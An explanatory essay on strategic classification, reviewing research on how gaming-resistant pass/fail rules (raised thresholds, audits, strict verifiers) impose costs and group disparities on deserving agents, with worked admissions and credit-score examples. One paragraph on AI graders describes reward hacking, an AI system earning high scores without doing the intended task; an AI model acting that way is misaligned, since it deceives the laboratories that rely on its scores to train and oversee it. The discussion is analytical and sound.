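# What gaming-resistant evaluation rules cost honest agents

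## What is a gaming-resistant rule, and how can it burden the honest?

A gaming-resistant rule is a pass-or-fail test that stays accurate even when the people or AI systems taking it try to look better than they are. Lenders, universities and employers want such rules, and so do the laboratories that use automatic graders to train and rank AI systems. Strategic classification, a field between machine learning and economics, studies pass-or-fail rules whose subjects can respond by spending effort or money to change the features the rule observes. Here, the institution is whoever sets and applies the rule, and the agent is the person or AI system being evaluated. An honest agent is one that deserves to pass on its true qualities, whether or not it also touches up its presentation to meet the rule. The definition allows for touching up because a strict rule can leave deserving agents little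 choice.

Suppose a university admits applicants on a single score between 0 and 1, and anyone whose true score is 0.5 or more deserves a place. The university sees only the score an applicant presents. Applicants can inflate that score, but a place isn't worth inflating it by more than 0.2. If the university sets its threshold, the score an agent must reach to pass, at 0.5, everyone with a true score of 0.3 or more gets in. So the university raises the threshold to 0.7. An applicant at 0.45 can now reach only 0.65 and has no reason to try. An applicant at 0.75 passes without inflating. But an applicant at 0.6, who deserves a place and would have passed the old test honestly, must now inflate by at least 0.1 or fail.

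As long as applicants inflate their scores whenever they gain from it, the university with the 0.7 threshold makes no mistakes. But the only applicants who inflate are now the deserving ones between 0.5 and 0.7, instead of the undeserving ones between 0.3 and 0.5 who did so under the old threshold. If true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two in five deserving applicants have to inflate to get in. If each tenth of a point of inflation cancels out half the value of a place, an applicant at 0.6 loses half that value, and an applicant just above 0.5 loses nearly all of it.

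### The game behind the example

The institution moves first by publishing a rule. Agents look at it, and those who would fail change what they present if passing is worth more than the change costs. The institution anticipates this, so before publishing, it works out how agents would respond to each possible rule and picks the one that does best after they respond. Economists call a game with this order a Stackelberg game and the rule the institution picks the Stackelberg solution, which is 0.7 in the example.

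Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, applied this reasoning to spam. An email provider commits to a filter, and senders probe it and then rewrite their messages. Brückner and Scheffer thought much earlier work was too pessimistic in assuming that senders want to do the filter as much damage as possible. A fraudster wants profit, and that goal is not the exact opposite of the provider's. On three of their four collections of email, filters built on the game did better over time than standard filters that ignored the sender's response. On the fourth, which covered only a few months, the advantage was slight.

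*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the game the form that most later work uses. In its example, a school notices that pupils from homes with many books do well and starts to count books in its admissions, so parents fill their attics with books that nobody reads. In the formal version, a player named Jury publishes a classifier *f*, which labels each possible set of features *x* as +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). A player named Contestant may then change *x* to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*), for a payoff of *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*). Moving from rejection to acceptance raises *f* by 2, so Contestant makes the change only if *c*(*x*, *y*) is less than 2. Jury's payoff is the probability that the final decision matches the correct label for the original *x*.

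According to Hardt and colleagues, the institution could publish its rule, let everyone respond, and still bring its error arbitrarily close to the lowest that any rule could achieve against such responses. It would not need secrecy, which they considered fragile because information about a rule leaks and outsiders can often infer the rule from past decisions. It could also find such a rule efficiently from a sample of correctly labelled cases.

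The promise holds for costs that Hardt and colleagues call separable. In the simplest case, every set of features has a price, and a change costs the difference in price, or nothing if the new features are cheaper. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. The institution can then calculate the price of every agent's features in its sample and try thresholds one by one. For each threshold, it assumes that everyone who could reach it at a cost below 2 will pass, and compares the result with the correct labels. It keeps the threshold with the fewest errors. The move from 0.5 to 0.7 is a simple example of this procedure. The institution finds the right cut-off among true scores, then publishes one that is higher by exactly as much as agents are willing to raise their scores.

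For costs in general, however, Hardt and colleagues prove that even closely approximating the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless a long-standing conjecture in computer science is false. *Strategic Classification* still supplies the standard definition a decade later. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) restates its game between Jury and Contestant and also describes the global optimum as computationally intractable. The model also assumes that the institution knows what it costs agents to change and that agents know the rule, although *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) points out that real agents seldom have full information about it.

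The institution uses the cost *c* only to predict who will change their features, and Jury's payoff does not fall when a deserving agent has to bear a higher cost to be classified correctly. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) study this omission in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* and prove that, for a broad class of costs, a gain in the institution's accuracy over the naive threshold always comes with a higher cost for those who deserve to pass.

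That burden can be small. Brückner and Scheffer counted how many words the senders in their model would add or delete to get past the filter. When changes were easiest to make, senders of spam altered about 32 words per message and senders of legitimate mail about three. When changes were difficult, legitimate senders altered nothing. Most legitimate mail is far from the boundary, much like the applicant at 0.75. Brückner and Scheffer mention legitimate newsletters as an exception, because they resemble spam closely enough that their senders have to take care not to trigger the filter. The burden falls on honest agents near the boundary, so its total size depends on how many of them there are.

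### Gaming, improvement and error

Gaming means changing the features a rule uses without changing the quality the institution wants to measure, while improvement changes the quality itself. Podimata distinguishes the two by which features the agent changes. Changing a causal feature makes the agent better qualified, and all other features are proxies. For example, a student who studies more has improved, but one who moves to a weaker school to get a better class rank has gamed the rule.

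In practice one activity can be both gaming and improvement. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, use preparation courses for the SAT, an American admissions test, as their example of gaming. They acknowledge that such courses expose students to some real content, but their model assumes the courses have no academic benefit. If the applicant at 0.6 gets to 0.7 by learning something, the higher threshold has produced something of value, and the effort is at most partly a burden. Milli and colleagues also assume that all the effort is gaming, but they grant that a rule that led unqualified people to improve might justify the burden it puts on qualified people.

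Gaming also differs from cheating, and deserving people do it too. The applicant at 0.6 who inflates to 0.7 is gaming by the definition above, but is still an honest agent. Milli and colleagues give the example of American borrowers who would repay their loans but still open a certain number of credit lines within a certain time because the scoring formula rewards it. An institution cannot tell from such behaviour alone whether an applicant is deserving.

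The institution can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive passes an agent or output that should fail, and a false negative fails one that should pass. Hu and colleagues write the two into the institution's objective as separate penalties:

*C*<sub>FP</sub> × P(undeserving and passes) + *C*<sub>FN</sub> × P(deserving and fails)

A lender that loses far more on a default than it earns on a good loan has a large *C*<sub>FP</sub> and will accept many false negatives to avoid a few false positives. An applicant who pays to move from 0.6 to 0.7 and gets in adds nothing to either term, because the institution counts the acceptance as a correct decision.

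### Four ways to harden a rule

Hardening is any change an institution makes to a rule so that gaming succeeds less often. Raising the threshold is the method in the example and the one theorists have studied most. To use it, the institution only has to estimate how far agents can move their scores, and doesn't need to know how any particular agent behaved.

An institution can also put less weight on evidence that is easy to fake. Milli and colleagues imagine a social network that ranks pages. The number of likes may predict quality well, but likes are easy to game, so a gaming-resistant rule will give them little weight. When the effort of changing features is linear, Hardt and colleagues' method weights each feature by how hard it is to change. They tested it on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that producing a longer text took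 a tenth of the effort of gaining a larger following, so word count got a tenth of the weight. Against simulated gaming, the resulting filter beat a standard one, even when gaming was slight and the assumptions about effort were wrong. But reducing the weight on easily faked evidence loses information. A page with many real likes loses the credit for them, and may now fail if likes were its best evidence.

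Checks with penalties work differently, because the threshold can stay where it was. If the university investigates one applicant in four, and the penalty for any inflation it finds is four times the value of a place, applicants gain nothing on average by inflating, even if it takes no effort or money. An applicant at 0.6 can then report 0.6 and pass. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) connects this idea to older work on tax compliance and law enforcement, which centers on how to combine the chance of detection with the severity of the penalty. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) finds that the best audit policy is simple when everyone above a threshold passes, but much harder to find when the institution must pick a fixed number of top scorers. Determining whether any audit policy would keep agents truthful can be computationally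 harder still, even with two agents. The checks burden honest agents with paperwork, delay, and the risk that an investigator mistakes a true report for a false one.

The remaining method is to narrow the range of accepted answers, and it matters most for AI systems. A grader is a program or AI model that judges an AI system's output, and a verifier is a grader that marks answers correct or incorrect, often to supply the reward in training. A lenient verifier leaves room for reward hacking, in which an AI system games the evaluation by earning a high score without doing the intended task. The laboratory can block many such outputs by accepting only answers that match a reference in a fixed form. But a verifier that expects "0.5" will also reject "one half", so an honest output fails because its form is unusual, even though the laboratory hasn't adjusted any score or raised any threshold.

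These methods overlap. Under Milli and colleagues' assumptions about costs, any rule is equivalent, for both the institution and deserving agents, to some threshold on the probability that an agent is qualified, so reweighting evidence has the same effect as raising the bar. This equivalence fails when some features are easier to change than others, as Hu and colleagues allow (a student can retake the SAT but cannot alter last year's grades). A single scale from worse to better is even harder to find when a verifier accepts only one form of answer.

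### Three burdens on honest agents

A deserving agent who meets a hardened rule may have to spend money, time or effort to pass. The applicant at 0.6 and the borrower with credit lines that serve no other purpose are both in this position. The burden can be far out of proportion to the agent's means. Milli and colleagues give the example of aid organisations that use machine learning to allocate help after a disaster. The people who ought to pass are those in need, and they may find it extremely hard to change anything about how they appear in the data.

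The rule can also wrongly reject a qualified agent. This does not happen in the opening example, because every applicant there can inflate by the same 0.2 and knows that it is necessary. It happens when either condition fails. An applicant at 0.6 who can add only 0.05 ends at 0.65, as does one who misjudges the threshold and adds too little, while one who refuses on principle to inflate stays at 0.6. All three are false negatives. Hu and colleagues show that when one group faces higher costs than another and a single rule must serve both, even the institution's best rule makes errors of this kind, and the guarantee that Hardt and colleagues offered no longer holds.

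The agent may also never apply. In *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection*, Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues (2024) model a firm that screens candidates with a classifier and then puts those who pass through an accurate but costly trial. Candidates do not know whether they are qualified, only what share of similar people who passed the screen turned out to be qualified. They apply if that share is at least as large as the cost of the trial, measured as a fraction of the job's value. If the share is six in ten, a candidate will apply only if the trial costs no more than 0.6 of the job's value.

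In this model, stricter screening can make applying more attractive. A higher threshold usually raises the share of people passing the screen who go on to succeed, and only those who pass bear the cost of the trial. When applicants bear the cost before the decision, as when they must first inflate a score, a higher threshold tends to make applying less attractive. Whether a stricter rule deters honest agents therefore depends on when they bear the cost. Horowitz and colleagues also find that, under mild conditions, the firm's choice of classifier can determine whether members of each group apply at all.

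An institution will have trouble noticing this last burden, because it measures its accuracy only on the agents who apply. It doesn't count a qualified person who never applies as a false negative.

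## How much does a higher bar cost those who deserve to pass?

Milli and colleagues define a rule's social burden as the average minimum cost that deserving agents would have to incur to pass. They prove that this burden rises when an institution makes a rule harder to pass in order to improve its accuracy. The proof needs little mathematics, but it relies on strong assumptions about what agents can change and what the changes cost.

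### The model

In the admissions example, a true score of 0.5 or more guaranteed that an applicant deserved a place. Milli and colleagues drop that guarantee. Each agent has features *x* and a label *y*, which is 1 if the agent deserves to pass and 0 otherwise, and the features only make the label more or less likely. The outcome likelihood is the probability that an agent with features *x* deserves to pass:

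*ℓ*(*x*) = P(*y* = 1 | *x*)

If a borrower has a likelihood of 0.6, six in ten borrowers with the same features would repay. Some deserving agents therefore have low likelihoods, and no rule that uses only the features can avoid every mistake.

The game is the one that Hardt and colleagues set out, except that the rule *f* gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Passing is therefore worth 1 instead of 2, and an agent changes its features from *x* to *x*′ only if that leads to a pass and the cost *c*(*x*, *x*′) is no more than 1. If Δ(*x*) stands for the features the agent presents after responding in this way, institutional utility is simply the rule's accuracy once everyone has responded:

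*U*(*f*) = P(*f*(Δ(*x*)) = *y*)

Each agent also has an individual burden, which is the cost of the cheapest change that leads to a pass, or zero if the agent passes already. Social burden is the average of this cost over deserving agents:

*B*(*f*) = E[min *c*(*x*, *x*′) | *y* = 1], with the minimum over all *x*′ such that *f*(*x*′) = 1

The proof also needs costs to be what Milli and colleagues call outcome monotonic. This means that moving to features with a higher likelihood has a cost, which grows the further the agent goes, while moving to features with the same or a lower likelihood costs nothing. They justify this by pointing out that it is harder to pay back loans than to go bankrupt. But the assumption also implies that the cost depends only on the starting and final likelihoods, whichever features the agent changes.

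### Why accuracy and burden rise together

Milli and colleagues reduce every rule to a threshold on likelihood. Suppose the lowest likelihood among the features a rule accepts is 0.7. An agent below 0.7 who wants to pass will aim for exactly 0.7, because going higher takes more effort and gains nothing. An agent above 0.7 whom the rule rejects can move down to an accepted point without effort. A plain threshold of 0.7 therefore passes the same agents for the same effort, so it has the same accuracy and social burden as the original rule.

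If nobody gamed, the most accurate threshold would be a likelihood of 0.5, since the institution should pass an agent who is more likely than not to deserve it. When agents do game, a threshold *τ* passes everyone who can reach it at a cost of 1 or less. Raising *τ* excludes the agents in this group with the lowest likelihoods. As long as those agents have likelihoods below 0.5, most of them are undeserving and accuracy improves. Once their likelihoods are above 0.5, accuracy falls. Accuracy therefore has a single peak, at the threshold *τ*\* that an agent at 0.5 can reach at a cost of exactly 1. This threshold, the Stackelberg solution, cannot be lower than 0.5, because an agent at 0.5 reaches 0.5 without gaming.

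The burden never falls as the threshold rises, because reaching a higher threshold never costs anyone less than reaching a lower one. To show that the burden increases, Milli and colleagues compare two thresholds that differ in accuracy. Because the accuracy differs, some agents must pass the lower threshold and fail the higher one. Passing the higher one would cost these agents more, and some of them are deserving, because every agent in the model has an above-zero likelihood of being deserving. So the average cost for deserving agents goes up. Any threshold more accurate than a threshold of 0.5 must be above 0.5, so it has a higher social burden.

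Gains in accuracy increase the burden only up to *τ*\*. An institution that has raised its threshold past that point can lower it to improve accuracy and reduce the burden. Milli and colleagues state the result more broadly in their abstract, as if every gain in accuracy increased the burden. The theorem also does not show how large the increase will be.

### A worked example

Suppose likelihoods are uniform between 0 and 1 and raising a likelihood costs 5 per unit, so that, as in the admissions example, nobody will raise theirs by more than 0.2. A threshold *τ* lets in everyone with a likelihood of at least *a* = *τ* − 0.2, and accuracy is 0.5 + *a* − *a*². Half of all agents deserve to pass, and their likelihoods tend to be higher, with a density of 2*ℓ*. The social burden is therefore the integral of 5(*τ* − *ℓ*) × 2*ℓ* from 0 to *τ*, or 5*τ*³/3.

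| Threshold | Accuracy | Social burden | Average spending by deserving agents | Deserving agents who fail, if all game when it pays | Deserving agents who fail, if they refuse to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.073 | 9% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.093 | 16% | 36% |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.113 | 25% | 49% |

The most accurate threshold is 0.7, which an agent at 0.5 can reach for exactly 1. Its accuracy is 0.75, the same as a threshold of 0.5 would achieve if nobody gamed, so raising the threshold recovers all the accuracy lost to gaming. But the errors fall on different people. Out of 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 deserve to pass, moving from 0.5 to 0.7 keeps out another 120 undeserving applicants and another 80 deserving ones, a net gain of 40 correct decisions.

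Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 provides three quarters of the accuracy gained by raising it to 0.7, with about 42% of the added burden. The burden rises by about 0.05 for each percentage point of accuracy between 0.5 and 0.6, but by 0.21 for the single point gained between 0.6 and 0.7. A threshold of 0.8 would be worse still, with the same accuracy as 0.6 and a burden of 0.85.

The best threshold depends on how much weight the institution gives to social burden. If a unit of burden matters one ninth as much as a unit of accuracy, the best threshold is 0.6. If it matters more than about a third as much, the best threshold is below 0.5, which is outside the range that Milli and colleagues consider. They argue that most institutions should choose a threshold between 0.5 and *τ*\*. A university, for example, may decide that a standardised test costing applicants hundreds of dollars isn't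 worth a very small improvement in its admissions. Agents may also need time to learn how to game a new rule, as when self-published romance authors traded tips in private chat groups on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. In such cases, Milli and colleagues suggest raising the threshold gradually instead of starting at *τ*\*.

### Costs that nobody would choose to pay

A deserving agent with a likelihood of 0.1 would have to spend 3 to reach a threshold of 0.7. Passing is worth only 1, so this agent will give up, but the social burden still includes the full 3. At this threshold, about four fifths of the burden consists of costs that no agent who weighs cost against benefit would incur. The average amount that deserving agents actually spend rises only from 0.073 to 0.113. The increase in the burden from 0.21 to 0.57 therefore greatly overstates the additional money or effort they spend.

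Milli and colleagues chose this measure because the minimum cost of passing does not depend on how agents behave. It is the same whether an agent incurs it, refuses to, or doesn't know that passing is possible. The obvious alternative, which they call social utility, is what deserving agents gain from passing minus the cost they incur. Calculating it requires working out who games and who gives up, usually by assuming that everyone responds optimally. Milli and colleagues think that assumption is too strong for real people.

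The drawback of this choice is that the measure has no upper limit for any one agent, even though an agent can always walk away and lose only the value of passing. Social utility accounts for the option to walk away. In the example, it falls from 0.84 at a threshold of 0.5 to 0.75 at 0.6 and 0.64 at 0.7. If agents respond optimally, 0.16 of the total loss of 0.20 comes from deserving agents who no longer pass and 0.04 from extra spending. A threshold of 0.6 still looks attractive, since it brings three quarters of the accuracy gain of 0.7 with 45% of the loss.

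The trade-off theorem holds under either measure. Milli and colleagues report that it also holds if the average includes undeserving agents. They left these agents out because passing can harm them, as when someone gets a loan and then defaults. The result about the social gap, the difference in burden between groups, holds only in part. With social utility, the disadvantaged group is still never better off, but the gap does not have to grow as the threshold rises.

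Later researchers have used social burden to study recourse, meaning the changes that would turn a rejection into an acceptance. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) treats social burden as the cost of false negatives, because it is zero when a rule passes every qualified person without requiring them to change. The paper also mentions that others in the field use "burden" for the average cost, so figures labelled "burden" may not be comparable.

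### More than one kind of quality, and real improvement

The assumption about costs is hard to accept when agents have several features. If strong mathematics with weak languages and the reverse predict success at university equally well, then in this model a student with either profile can present the other at no cost, which hardly any real student could do. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) found with real data that, without the reduction to a single threshold, rules that are about equally accurate can place quite different burdens on deserving agents. An institution might therefore be able to reduce the burden without giving up accuracy, which the theorem rules out for a single scale between 0.5 and *τ*\*.

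The model also leaves out real improvement. If some agents do improve, a higher threshold can exclude people the institution would like to accept. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), some unqualified agents put in just enough real work to reach the threshold, and the firm loses them if it raises the threshold slightly. This loss is only one term in the firm's calculation, but it is a reason not to raise the threshold that does not exist when all effort is gaming.

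Whether agents game or improve also depends on the institution. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* describes an applicant who falls one point short of a lender's threshold. The applicant can close the gap by earning a credential, at a cost of 0.6, or by overstating assets, at a cost of 0.2. If the lender detects 5% of false statements, the risk of a penalty raises the expected cost of lying to 0.3, and the applicant lies. If it detects 40%, the expected cost is 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential. The scoring rule and the applicant's costs before any penalty are the same in both cases, so assuming that applicants only game is reasonable at the 5% detection rate but not at 40%.

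Social burden is defined using the lowest-cost change that gets an agent accepted, honest or not, so it can understate the cost to agents who won't lie. In this example, with no checks, the applicant's individual burden is 0.2, the cost of a false statement, but an applicant unwilling to lie faces a cost of 0.6. The measure is still too high as an estimate of the average cost to deserving agents.

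### Agents who respond imperfectly

If agents responded perfectly to a threshold of 0.7 in the worked example, none would present a feature between 0.5 and 0.7, and a fifth of all agents would present exactly 0.7. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, point to several settings where agents did not produce this pattern. American credit scores from 2003 ran smoothly through 620, a common cut-off for prime-rate loans. Yelp, a review site, rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which affects how many customers a restaurant gets, but the ratings showed no significant jump at the rounding points. New York's high-school exit exams did show jumps at the pass marks, but these came from teachers who raised marks while grading, and they disappeared after the state reformed its grading procedures in 2012.

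This evidence is indirect. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth distribution of credit scores could also mean that lenders used different cut-offs or looked at other information. But they also cite a field experiment in Kenya in which participants saw the exact formula and tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, though by widely varying amounts. Differences in cost cannot explain why people miss the threshold, because cost affects whether a perfectly informed agent moves, not where the agent aims.

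Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore propose a model called noisy response, in which each agent responds optimally to a slightly wrong idea of the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and an agent has a likelihood of 0.6. If the agent believes the threshold is 0.65, it spends 0.25 and fails. If it believes the threshold is 0.75, it spends 0.75 and passes, although 0.5 would have been enough. If it believes the threshold is 0.85, it gives up, because it would have to spend 1.25.

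They also prove a result that does not depend on this kind of error. In any population where agents never spend more than passing is worth, and where nobody who passes would fail at a lower threshold, the most accurate threshold is no higher than the one for perfect responders, so the social burden is no higher either. In the worked example, agents below 0.5 never reach 0.7 because doing so would take more than passing is worth to them. Raising the threshold above 0.7 can therefore only exclude agents above 0.5, most of whom deserve to pass. The usual assumption of perfect responses thus leads to the highest burden in the class.

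In most cases the best threshold will be lower than 0.7. Suppose half of all agents never change their features. If the institution lowers its threshold slightly from 0.7, it lets in some gaming agents with likelihoods just under 0.5, who are almost as likely to be deserving as not. It also lets in some non-gaming agents with likelihoods just under 0.7, most of whom are deserving. Accuracy improves until the threshold reaches 0.6, where accuracy is 0.74 and the burden is 0.36. An institution that wrongly assumed that everyone games would have stayed at 0.7, with a lower accuracy of 0.73 and a higher burden on deserving agents of 0.57.

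Jagadeesan and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 100,000 individuals. The best threshold and the burden both fell as the share of agents who never respond increased, and when everyone responded, both fell as responses became noisier. (They write in their introduction that noise makes the threshold more conservative, but the simulation shows the opposite.) They also prove that noise makes the burden strictly lower when cost equals the distance moved. An institution needs to know how noisy responses are to set such a threshold, and Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest asking a sample of agents what they think the rule is.

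A lower social burden does not mean that confusion makes agents better off, because social burden excludes the effort lost by those who fail, such as the agent who spent 0.25. The burden falls because the institution recognises the confusion and sets a lower bar than it otherwise would. The result also leaves out people who put in more effort than passing is worth to them, as an anxious applicant might. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) moves further from perfect rationality by basing its agents on prospect theory, in which people weigh gains and losses differently and misjudge probabilities. It proves that a Stackelberg solution still exists under certain continuity conditions, but this does not establish whether an institution should lower its threshold.

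### Nash equilibria and the order of play

The Stackelberg solution also assumes that the institution commits to a threshold and keeps it while agents respond. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Suppose the threshold in the worked example is 0.6. All agents with likelihoods between 0.4 and 0.6 then present 0.6, and the institution cannot tell them apart. Half of them deserve to pass, so it gains nothing by rejecting them all. If it raised the threshold to 0.7 and agents kept presenting the same features, it would also reject everyone whose true likelihood is between 0.6 and 0.7, and accuracy would drop from 0.74 to 0.71. It therefore has no reason to raise the threshold unless it can commit to the new one, in which case it expects the agents above 0.5 to change their features to reach 0.7.

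At a threshold of 0.55, only 45% of the agents who gamed their way up to it would be deserving, and the institution would want to exclude them. The Nash equilibria in the example therefore run from 0.6 to 0.7. Milli and colleagues prove that, if costs are continuous and agents exist at every likelihood, the Nash equilibria always form a range with the Stackelberg threshold at the top. The Stackelberg threshold has a social burden of 0.57 in the example, and the other equilibria have lower burdens, down to 0.36. They offer this as a further argument for Nash equilibria, which Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer had already preferred in 2012 because real people respond too imperfectly to justify the Stackelberg threshold. But an institution still has to choose a lower burden deliberately, because the Stackelberg threshold is itself a Nash equilibrium.

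These equilibria may also be fragile. Jagadeesan and colleagues studied stable thresholds, which are closely related to Nash equilibria. A threshold is stable if the institution has no reason to change it after retraining on the features agents currently present. They prove that if some randomly chosen agents never respond and the rest respond perfectly, no stable threshold exists, however few the non-responders are. Suppose one agent in ten never responds and the threshold is 0.6. The only agents who appear between 0.5 and 0.6 are non-responders, and most of them deserve to pass, so the institution lowers its threshold to 0.5. Agents with true likelihoods from 0.3 upwards now game their way to 0.5, and the institution raises the threshold just enough to exclude them. Agents adjust again, and the threshold keeps rising in small steps until it is just below 0.6, when the institution lowers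 it to 0.5 again. The burden never exceeds 0.36 in this cycle, but agents who have to adjust at every step may bear a burden more than once.

With noise, agents aim at slightly different thresholds, so they no longer bunch at one point with an empty stretch below it. Stable thresholds then exist again, even if some agents never respond. In the simulation, the stable threshold with noise was lower than the lowest stable threshold with perfect responses.

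An institution gives up the first move if it retrains very often. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that whoever adapts more slowly effectively leads, because the other side has time to respond fully to each move. Their example is ride-sharing drivers who logged off together to make the platform's algorithm raise fares, then logged back on for the higher pay.

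Agents who lead may game less. Zrnic and colleagues analyse an institution that predicts a score by linear regression and agents who can shift their features by up to a fixed amount. Agents shift as far as they can when the institution leads, but they hold back when they lead, because a large shift would make the institution put less weight on the features. If the features' true effect has size 1 and the limit on the shift is 2, agents who lead shift by 1 instead of 2, and their gain in predicted score rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The loss that gaming adds to the institution's predictions also falls, from 0.4 to 0.25. With the same effect size and a limit of 1 or less, it makes no difference who leads.

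This example has no pass mark, so it does not show that deserving agents would pass with less effort. Zrnic and colleagues also analyse a classifier, and again find that neither side does worse when agents lead. But in that model only the undeserving agents change their features, so deserving agents have no effort to save.

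## Who bears most of the burden?

Social burden is an average over all deserving agents, so a modest figure can hide a heavy burden on one group. Milli and colleagues therefore calculate it separately for an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group B. They call the difference the social gap:

*G*(*f*) = *B*(*f* | group B) − *B*(*f* | group A)

They see two dangers in a large gap. A deserving member of B may decide that applying isn't worth the cost, while an equally qualified member of A applies. A member of B who pays the cost and passes may also remain at a disadvantage afterwards, for example because of student loans.

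### Weaker features or higher costs

A gap can arise because deserving members of B look weaker on the features the institution measures. Suppose an employer counts grammatical errors in job applications because careless applicants make more of them. Non-native speakers also make errors for reasons unrelated to care, so a careful non-native speaker gets a lower likelihood than an equally careful native speaker. A postcode or name can have a similar effect by revealing group membership. If a smaller share of B deserves to pass, any feature that reveals membership lowers the likelihood for everyone in B, including those who deserve to pass.

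Let *F*<sub>A</sub>(*ℓ*) and *F*<sub>B</sub>(*ℓ*) be the shares of A's and B's deserving members whose likelihood is *ℓ* or less. Milli and colleagues call B disadvantaged in features if *F*<sub>B</sub>(*ℓ*) is greater than *F*<sub>A</sub>(*ℓ*) at every likelihood between 0 and 1. A larger share of B's deserving members will then be below the institution's threshold, wherever it is set.

It follows that a higher threshold widens the gap. If raising a likelihood costs *α* per unit, a small increase in the threshold adds the same amount to the burden of every deserving agent below it and nothing to anyone else's. The burden on each group therefore grows in proportion to the share of its deserving members below the threshold, and that share is always larger in B. Adding up the increases from 0 to *τ* gives

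*G*(*τ*) = *α* ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*τ*</sup> [*F*<sub>B</sub>(*ℓ*) − *F*<sub>A</sub>(*ℓ*)] d*ℓ*

which is positive and increases with *τ*. Milli and colleagues prove the same for many costs that are not linear. They require only that the extra cost of starting a little lower never shrinks as the threshold rises.

The same change may also cost one group more than the other. Milli and colleagues call B disadvantaged in cost if every change costs its members *κ* > 1 times as much as it costs members of A. Wealthy people who want a social media company to classify them as influencers can buy followers, while others have to attract them. Many universities stop the tenure clock for a year after a birth, for fathers as well as mothers. The policy widened the gap between the shares of men and women who got tenure, perhaps because women still did more of the childcare, so men got more research done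 in the extra year.

If the deserving members of both groups have the same features, the burden on B is *κ* times the burden on A. The gap is then (*κ* − 1) times the burden on A, so it grows whenever that burden does. An institution won't detect this gap by comparing the two groups' scores before anyone games, because those scores will be the same.

The worked example from the previous section can illustrate both cases. Population A is the one used there, with likelihoods spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a cost of 5 per unit. In one case, B has the same cost but low likelihoods are more common, with a density that falls linearly from 2 at a likelihood of 0 to zero at a likelihood of 1. In the other, B has the same likelihoods as A but a cost of 10 per unit.

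| Threshold | Burden on A | Burden on B, weaker features | Gap | Burden on B, double costs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 1.11 | 0.54 | 1.14 | 0.57 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 roughly doubles the gap in the first version and nearly triples it in the second, but the ratio of B's burden to A's does not rise. With double costs, B's burden is twice A's at every threshold, and with weaker features the ratio falls slightly. If B has both disadvantages, they compound. At a threshold of 0.7, B's burden is 2.23 and the gap is 1.66, well above the 1.11 sum of the two separate gaps.

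Whether the gap widens also depends on the measure. It can shrink under social utility, which subtracts what deserving agents spend from what they gain by passing. Suppose nearly all deserving members of A have likelihoods close to 0.52, nearly all those of B have likelihoods close to 0.45, and raising the likelihood costs both groups 5 per unit. At a threshold of 0.5, members of A gain 1 and members of B net 0.75. At 0.7, members of A spend 0.9 and net 0.1, while members of B give up because they would have to spend 1.25. The gap in social utility narrows from 0.25 to 0.1 because A has also lost almost everything, but the gap in social burden widens from 0.25 to 0.35.

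An institution can also miss the gap if it looks only at pass rates. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* points out that equal pass rates among qualified people do not ensure a small gap in burden. Suppose a rule accepts 80% of deserving agents in each group before anyone changes anything, and the rejected ones are 0.05 short of the threshold in A and 0.3 short in B. At a cost of 5 per unit, the average burden across all deserving agents is 0.05 in A and 0.3 in B.

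Research on recourse, the advice given to rejected applicants, shows a related pattern. Such advice is robust if following it would still lead to acceptance after the institution replaces its model, which usually means doing more than the current model requires. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) compared robustness with several measures of disparity on three datasets. In most settings, more robust advice was associated with a higher social burden, and it also made recourse harder for minority groups. This is only an analogy for hardening, because the applicants are protecting themselves against a change of model and the institution isn't trying to stop gaming. But the mechanism is similar, since an extra margin of safety is hardest to reach for those who start furthest from acceptance.

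### Credit scores and race

Milli and colleagues looked for these conditions in a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. They counted a borrower as having defaulted if a debt went unpaid for at least 90 days during the following 18 to 24 months. They compared the scores of Black and white borrowers who had not defaulted.

Among borrowers who repaid, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. At every score, the share of repaying borrowers with that score or lower was at least as high among Black borrowers as among white borrowers, as the first theorem requires. The probability of repayment also increased with the score, so a threshold on the score works like a threshold on that probability. Lenders typically set the cut-off for their best rates at 58 on this scale.

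To calculate the social gap, Milli and colleagues also needed the cost of raising a score. They had no data on this, so they assumed a fixed cost per point. The social gap widened as the threshold rose from 0 to 100, and it widened faster when the cost per point was higher. It widened faster still in a second calculation, where they assumed that each point cost Black borrowers more. They considered this plausible because reducing debt is one way to improve a score, and a persistent wage gap makes that harder for Black borrowers on average.

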